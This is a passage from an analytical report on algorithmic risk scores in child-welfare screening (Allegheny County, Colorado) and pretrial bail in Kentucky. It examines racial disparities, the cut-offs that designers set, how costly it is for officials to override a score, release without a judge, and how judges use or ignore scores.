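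An effect of 1.7 points also looks large for a change at the hotline. About 9 percent of the GPS reports that staff screened in led to a removal within three months. If the only change were that staff screened in 3.3 fewer of every 100 Black families, and those families were typical of the ones investigated, the removal gap would fall by about 0.3 points. Staff may have investigated high-risk families in place of low-risk ones, which would change removals more than one would expect from the total number of investigations. But in a Michigan study that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of the unexplained racial gap in foster-care placements. The true effect in Allegheny County may therefore be well below half of the gap.

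### Why the Allegheny studies disagree

Other evaluations found less change. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who studied the faulty scores, reported no change in racial disparities after the tool's launch. The first Stanford evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

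| Study | What it compares | Period | Racial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues | Staff with the AFST and the AFST alone | Four years of decisions | 9-point gap instead of 20 |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Reports with the same displayed score | December 2016 to December 2019 | Other factors explain the gap |
| De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova | Reports before and after the launch | Up to December 2017 | No change |
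| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Children reported before and after the launch | January 2015 to May 2018 | No large or consistent differences |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Reports before and after the launch | January 2010 to September 2019 | Gap 3.3 points smaller |

Cheng and Stapleton's result does not cover decisions made before 2016, so it does not conflict with any before-and-after study. The findings that do conflict are "no change" and a fall of about 3 points.

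Sample size explains the difference between the two studies' findings better than length of follow-up does. Fogliato and colleagues' main data include about 11,000 reports from after the launch. If half involved a Black child and staff screened in about half of all reports, the margin of error on the later gap would be about 2 points either way, before allowing for uncertainty about the earlier gap. A study of that size could easily miss a 3-point change. Length of follow-up is a weaker explanation because a study that ended in 2017 should have caught the largest effect. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly rebounded, though the reduction lasted among high-risk reports.

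The evidence therefore favors a modest narrowing, but it does not prove that the score caused it. The county also relaxed its home-visit rule for young children when it introduced the AFST. Reports involving Black children tend to include more young children, so the new rule could have affected the two groups differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for children's ages, but that would not fully remove the effect of a rule that changed how staff handled one age group. However, the home-visit rule does not easily explain why the effect was concentrated among high-risk reports.

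In a 2023 draft of the paper, two authors disclosed that they had developed the AFST and stated that nobody had commissioned the analysis. The draft reported a 19 percent reduction in the screening gap, compared with 31 percent in the published article. It also reported a 70 percent reduction in the removal gap, but only among investigated families, whereas the article's 48 percent covers all GPS reports.

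### Black children in the Colorado trial

Colorado's randomized trial avoids the problem of other policies changing at the same time. Grimon and Mills, who registered the trial in advance, report in their 2025 draft that access to the score reduced disparities in children's health and in their contact with the agency. When teams decided cases without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of the trial, racial disparities in agency contact fell most among low-risk children.

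Colorado's tool had no default, so a default cannot explain this result. A low score may have reassured teams about Black families they would otherwise have investigated, but the trial did not test that explanation directly.

The evidence about Black children is thin because they made up only 4 percent of the children in contact with the agency. At that share, the trial's 4,681 children would include fewer than 200 Black children, or under 100 in each group if the lottery split them evenly. A comparison of how often teams investigated them with and without the score would have a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points.

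## Who makes the decision when the score is only advice?

Judges and call screeners still decide most cases, but other people determine part of the outcome before and after them. A legislature or agency chooses which scores lead to which recommendation. Staff gather and present the facts, and procedural rules determine how much extra work an official must do to disagree. In Kentucky, court staff also release some defendants without a judge considering their cases.

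### Who sets the cut-off

Even after defendants are ranked by risk, somebody has to choose what share of them to recommend for release. In some services, the supply determines the cut-off. Albright gives the example of housing for homeless people, where agencies rank applicants by need and offer homes in that order until none are left. Bail has no fixed supply, so a state can recommend release for any share of defendants.

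Kentucky's 2011 bail reform, HB 463, made release without money bail the default in 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. The state set the cut-off for this default at 14 points on the risk score. A cut-off of 2 points would have encouraged judges to require money bail more often than they already did.

The cut-off also determines which decisions count as overrides. A judge who set money bail for a defendant with a score of 8 was overriding the default. If the state had chosen a cut-off of 4, which would have matched judges' existing practice, the same decision would not have been an override. Kentucky's high override rate therefore partly reflects disagreement between judges and legislators about how many people to release, not only doubts about the tool.

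The state's pretrial agency, not the legislature, set the high-risk cutoff at 14. The statute refers to low and moderate risk, and the agency decided which scores belonged to each level. In March 2011, the agency moved a score of 13 from high to moderate risk, so defendants with a 13 came under the default for moderate-risk defendants when HB 463 took effect in June.

In Virginia, the legislature chose the share of offenders to divert, and the sentencing commission looked for the cutoff score that would select that share. In Allegheny County, the child-welfare agency sets the score ranges for its own default decisions.

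Wherever a court adopts the PSA, someone must also decide which scores lead to which recommendations and set this out in a local table. Some places call this table a decision-making framework and others a release conditions matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts use the PSA, encourages local officials, typically judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and pretrial staff, to write the table together.

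Two counties can use the same tool and produce different advice about the same person, because their tables for turning scores into recommendations can differ. In an invented example, a defendant scores 3 for the risk of missing court and 4 for the risk of a new crime. Under one county's table, the recommendation might be release with a monthly phone call, and under another's it might be cash bail.

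Judges who help write a table are using their discretion in advance for every future defendant. Judges who join the court later inherit those choices. The tables can also give the score little influence, as in Indiana, where they give the charge more weight than the risk level.

### The staff who prepare the case

*Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes how Kentucky now divides the work before a bail decision. A pretrial services specialist enters the police citation and interviews the defendant. Since 2017, a separate group of risk assessment specialists has calculated the PSA. Unless the defendant qualifies for release without a judge's review, the pretrial specialist presents the case to a judge, usually within 24 hours of booking. The judge receives the citation, the defendant's court history, a national criminal-record check, and a report with the risk scores and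 a recommendation.

These employees have no formal power to set bail, but they control much of what the judge knows. Kentucky's old checklist gave them some control over the score as well, because it added 2 points if nobody had verified the defendant's local address. Suppose a defendant had 12 points from his record. If the officer reached his sister and she confirmed the address, he stayed at moderate risk and the release default applied. If she didn't answer the phone, he had 14 points and no default. (The defendant is invented, but the points are real.)

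The PSA does not depend on an interview, so an unanswered phone call no longer changes the score. An interview may still matter for the default, because since 2012 the statute has limited the duty to release to defendants whom pretrial staff can interview and identify. The Kentucky Court of Justice tells defendants in *Pretrial Services* that the interview is voluntary. A defendant who refuses to talk, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, might therefore lose the benefit of the default.

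Separating the interview from the scoring also makes it harder for an officer to adjust the score to match their opinion of the person interviewed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, cites studies in which court officers elsewhere manipulated a tool's criteria to get a result closer to their own evaluation. In one of the courts Esthappan studied, the tool did not use interviews, but pretrial officers added information from interviews to the case file. In some places, pretrial officers can also override the tool's recommendation themselves, out of public view.

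Judges' trust in the score may depend on how well they know the people who deliver it. Judges in a southern county who hardly knew the pretrial officers were more skeptical of the scores than judges in the other three courts. But the comparison covers only four courts, and they used different tools, which could also explain the difference.

Judges influence the staff in turn. For later hearings in Kentucky, a pretrial specialist may fill in a spreadsheet with the details a particular judge prefers to see. None of this evidence shows how often the staff's choices change a defendant's outcome, because studies of overrides usually start from the recommendation that reached the judge.

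### What an override costs

A judge, screener or immigration officer who wants to depart from a recommendation may have to do nothing at all, say a few words, write an explanation or persuade a supervisor. The share of officials' decisions that depart from the advice varies along with this cost:

| Official and advice | What a departure requires | How often they depart |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing judges, recommendation of a milder sentence (2016) | Nothing | 58% |
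| Kentucky bail judges, release default for moderate risk (just after the 2011 law) | A brief spoken reason | 69% |
| Kentucky bail judges, release default for low risk (same period) | A brief spoken reason | 43% |
| Allegheny hotline staff, flag to investigate (2016–18) | A supervisor's written reason | 39% |
| ICE officers, advice to detain (before June 2017) | A supervisor who may reverse the release | Almost never |

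Officials seem to depart from the advice less often when doing so takes more effort, but the table doesn't prove that effort is the reason. In Kentucky and Virginia, where overrides took little effort, they let judges be stricter than the advice. In Allegheny County and at ICE, where overrides took more effort, they required officials to take the risk of closing a report or releasing someone. The same ICE officers overrode advice to release people well over half the time, so fear of a bad release could explain much of the difference. A better test would change only the effort, for example by requiring a written reason in randomly chosen cases.

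Kentucky does require written reasons at a later stage, though not for departing from a score. *Rule RCr 4.38* of the Kentucky Rules of Criminal Procedure covers defendants who have not been arraigned and are still in jail 24 hours after a judge set their release conditions because they cannot meet those conditions. The pretrial officer must identify them to the judge. If a defendant applies in writing, the judge must review the conditions and record the reasons if they are left unchanged.

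This rule makes it slightly harder to detain someone for lack of money, whatever his risk level. But the judge has to review the conditions only if the defendant applies, and someone who has been in jail for a day without a lawyer may not know he can apply.

When a judge sets money bail, the defendant's release also depends on whether they can pay. In Kentucky, a $500 cash bail requires the whole $500 plus filing fees, but a partially secured bail usually requires 10 percent, or $50. If two judges override the same recommendation and set bail at $500, the defendant can therefore go free under one and stay in jail under the other. The two decisions would look identical in a database that records only whether the judge followed the default.

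Higher courts do little to discourage judges from overriding a score. Garrett and Monahan point out in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, has no detailed regulations on the use of risk assessment, including standards for judicial review. A defendant who thinks a judge was wrong to ignore his low score has little to base an appeal on.

The informal risks to a judge come mostly from leniency. Judges told Esthappan that they feared a news story about someone they had released, but they saw no comparable process for holding a judge to account for detaining a low-risk person. Requiring the same paperwork for lenient and harsh departures from the score would not make them equally risky for the judge.

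### Release without a judge

For some defendants in Kentucky, the score is now part of a release rule rather than advice to a judge. Under the state's Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, earlier called Administrative Release, pretrial staff release a defendant on his own recognizance without calling a judge if the charge and the risk assessment both meet the criteria. Other cases go to a judge in the usual way, so the protocol itself cannot detain anyone.

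The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy says the program began in 2015. Release without a judge became mandatory for most misdemeanors in 2017 (on 1 January, according to Darcy). It was optional for many low-level felonies, but nobody was using that option.

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kentucky's Supreme Court issued an emergency order that also made release mandatory for defendants charged with nonviolent, nonsexual Class D felonies, the least serious felony class, unless the tool rated them high risk for new criminal activity. Defendants at high risk of missing court could still qualify for release, but under supervision.

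The justices narrowed the program again in August 2021. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule* (2021), they excluded everyone at high risk of missing court and people charged with Class D drug felonies whose risk was moderate or high. They also excluded people arrested on an indictment warrant for other nonviolent Class D felonies, but dropped the requirement to supervise those who still qualified.

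The protocol remains in force. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders* lists amended versions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, the court system's website still described the program as covering low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors and certain Class D felonies.

The felony releases show how much difference a requirement can make. Between 2017 and 2020, Kentucky had a risk tool and permission to release these defendants without a judge, but nobody used that permission. The 2020 order required staff to use it. The center reports that more people in Kentucky went free before trial during the pandemic, but the order cannot account for the whole increase, because judges and police were also trying to keep the virus from spreading in jails.

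In these cases, the Supreme Court's justices used their judgment when they chose which charges and risk levels qualify for release, and they can add or remove a whole category of defendants with one order. But they cannot consider individual circumstances, so a defendant who meets the criteria is released even if a judge who read the police report would have worried about him.

The protocol also changes what judges' agreement rates mean. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges used to grant non-financial release to 50 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants. Staff then start releasing 40 of the 100, including 35 whom judges would have released. Judges see the other 60 and, deciding exactly as before, release 15. Their agreement rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, while the number of people released rises from 50 to 55. A researcher who compared only the judges' decisions before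 and after the change would wrongly conclude that judges had become less willing to follow the tool.

### How judges use scores in court

Esthappan found that judges in four large urban courts tended to rely on risk scores when doing so was useful to them and to dismiss the scores otherwise. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, or 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in these courts. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders and spent 50 hours watching bond court in a midwestern county.

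One judge, called Garcia in the article, described a 62-year-old defendant charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The tool rated him high risk, and staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring if she released him. She rejected the recommendation because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her hear the case of a man with a low score who had allegedly carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine. When the public defender cited the low score to argue for release, she interrupted him and ordered detention.

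Both decisions may have been sensible. An old record can make a man in his sixties look more dangerous than he is, and the score did not account for the weapon. But a score does little to constrain a judge who can always find a reason to prefer her own view, even if she refers to it in every hearing.

Other judges used scores as a shortcut. One said he turned straight to the score when he had no time to read the file. Another found scores helpful only when they were very high or very low, much like the child-welfare workers in Wildeman's study. A third advised following the tool closely when a judge already planned to release the defendant on recognizance, but treated it as a looser guide in other cases. A judge who consults the tool mainly to confirm a decision will often agree with it, even though it has little influence on her.

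Judges also used the scores to justify their decisions in public. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with a statement that a statistically validated tool guided the judge's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they habitually began with "despite" and added a brief assessment of the case. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions. Some of the interviews support this, but the judge who cited a score to a victim did so to defend leniency. The study did not systematically measure outcomes, so it cannot show which use is more common or whether judges would have decided differently without a score.

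In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. At least 16 percent therefore reported often deciding as the tool recommended without often agreeing with its scores. Some may have felt pressure to comply, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

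Earlier fieldwork found more open resistance. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared criminal courts with online newsrooms. Both had a gap, which Christin calls "decoupling", between what algorithms were supposed to do and what they did. Legal professionals and journalists resisted the algorithms by dragging their feet, manipulating the data or openly criticizing the tools. According to Esthappan's summary of this research, judges in one southern courtroom saw the scores as a form of monitoring that devalued their expertise, and effectively ignored the scores.

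A score that a judge ignores has no effect on anyone, but one she cites selectively makes her decision look more objective and harder to challenge, even if it doesn't change the decision. Judges may also ignore a tool because of how their courts are organized, not because they are resisting it, according to Pruss's interviews in Pennsylvania.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments can test selective use more directly than interviews. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They tested whether participants followed an algorithm despite warning signs from other sources, and whether they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. They call the second habit "selective adherence".

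| Experiment | Participants | Over-reliance on the algorithm? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This suggests that the problem is how people take advice generally, and that replacing an algorithm with an expert would not remove it.

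The third experiment, the only one with a sample of civil servants, did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result they had not expected. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people in general follow algorithmic advice selectively than that officials do.

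Stevenson told The Intercept that Kentucky judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. If so, judges used the same label to support whatever they already expected. But Albright later traced most of the unequal benefit to differences between judges, so individual judges reading the label differently by race probably explains only a small part of it.

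### Does discretion defeat the designers?

On one view, advisory tools have little effect because people are free to depart from them. Stevenson and Doleac argue in a brief for the American Constitution Society that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Figures from Kentucky support this. Under the same default, some judges granted non-financial release in almost no cases and others in more than 70 percent. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself had an effect of only about 5 or 6 percentage points near the cut-off, so the choice of judge would have mattered far more to a defendant there than the recommendation.

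The opposing view is that advisory scores shift power to the people who design them, while officials keep the blame. Ben Green makes a version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for errors that a human was supposed to catch.

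The evidence partly supports Green on oversight. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Allegheny County's staff protected families by making up for many scores that were wrongly low, but this did not alert anyone to the software fault, which went unnoticed for years.

Designers' power is harder to assess. Albright describes Kentucky's recommendations as a form of "algorithmic social engineering". The term, from a 2020 paper of that name by Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson, means using an algorithm to push decision-makers toward an outcome that the designer prefers. Cowgill and Stevenson emphasize the limits of this strategy.

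Suppose an agency wants more releases and starts labeling defendants "low risk" when their chance of misconduct is 30 percent, instead of the 10 percent that judges expect (invented figures). Judges may release more people at first. As more "low-risk" defendants return on new charges, judges learn that the agency is using the label to get more releases, and they stop relying on it. The agency can then no longer tell them who really is low risk. If judges were detaining people because they valued caution rather than because they lacked information, altered predictions were never likely to change their decisions for long.

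Cowgill and Stevenson recommend keeping predictions separate from preferences. HB 463 did this fairly well, because it left the scoring alone and openly attached a recommendation to the risk levels. A judge could believe that a defendant was moderate risk and still disagree with the legislature about releasing him. This openness may have preserved judges' trust in the risk levels, but it also made the legislature's preference easy to recognize and reject.

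Designers gain more power when officials cannot easily reject their choices. At ICE, where supervisors could reverse an officer's decision, the release rate fell by half after the agency removed the release recommendation from its tool. Kentucky's pre-arraignment protocol goes further by letting staff release some people without a judge. Suppose two men have the same moderate score. One is charged with shoplifting and meets the criteria, so staff release him under the Supreme Court's order. The other is charged with misdemeanor assault, so his case goes to a judge, who can set aside the default of release by saying "flight risk".

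The claim that officials keep the blame is only partly right. If Albright's explanation is correct, a judge who follows a recommendation to release shares the blame with the legislature, while one who releases someone against the score may be blamed more. Blame therefore depends on which way the official departs from the recommendation, and it gives designers more influence when they recommend detention than when they recommend release.

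Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they show that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in practice, and then submit the plan for public review and approval. Kentucky would have had difficulty meeting this requirement in 2011, when little field evidence existed. Dane County's randomized trial shows that a court can collect such evidence, but officials may not wait for it. The county extended the PSA to all eligible defendants in custody long before the trial's final results.
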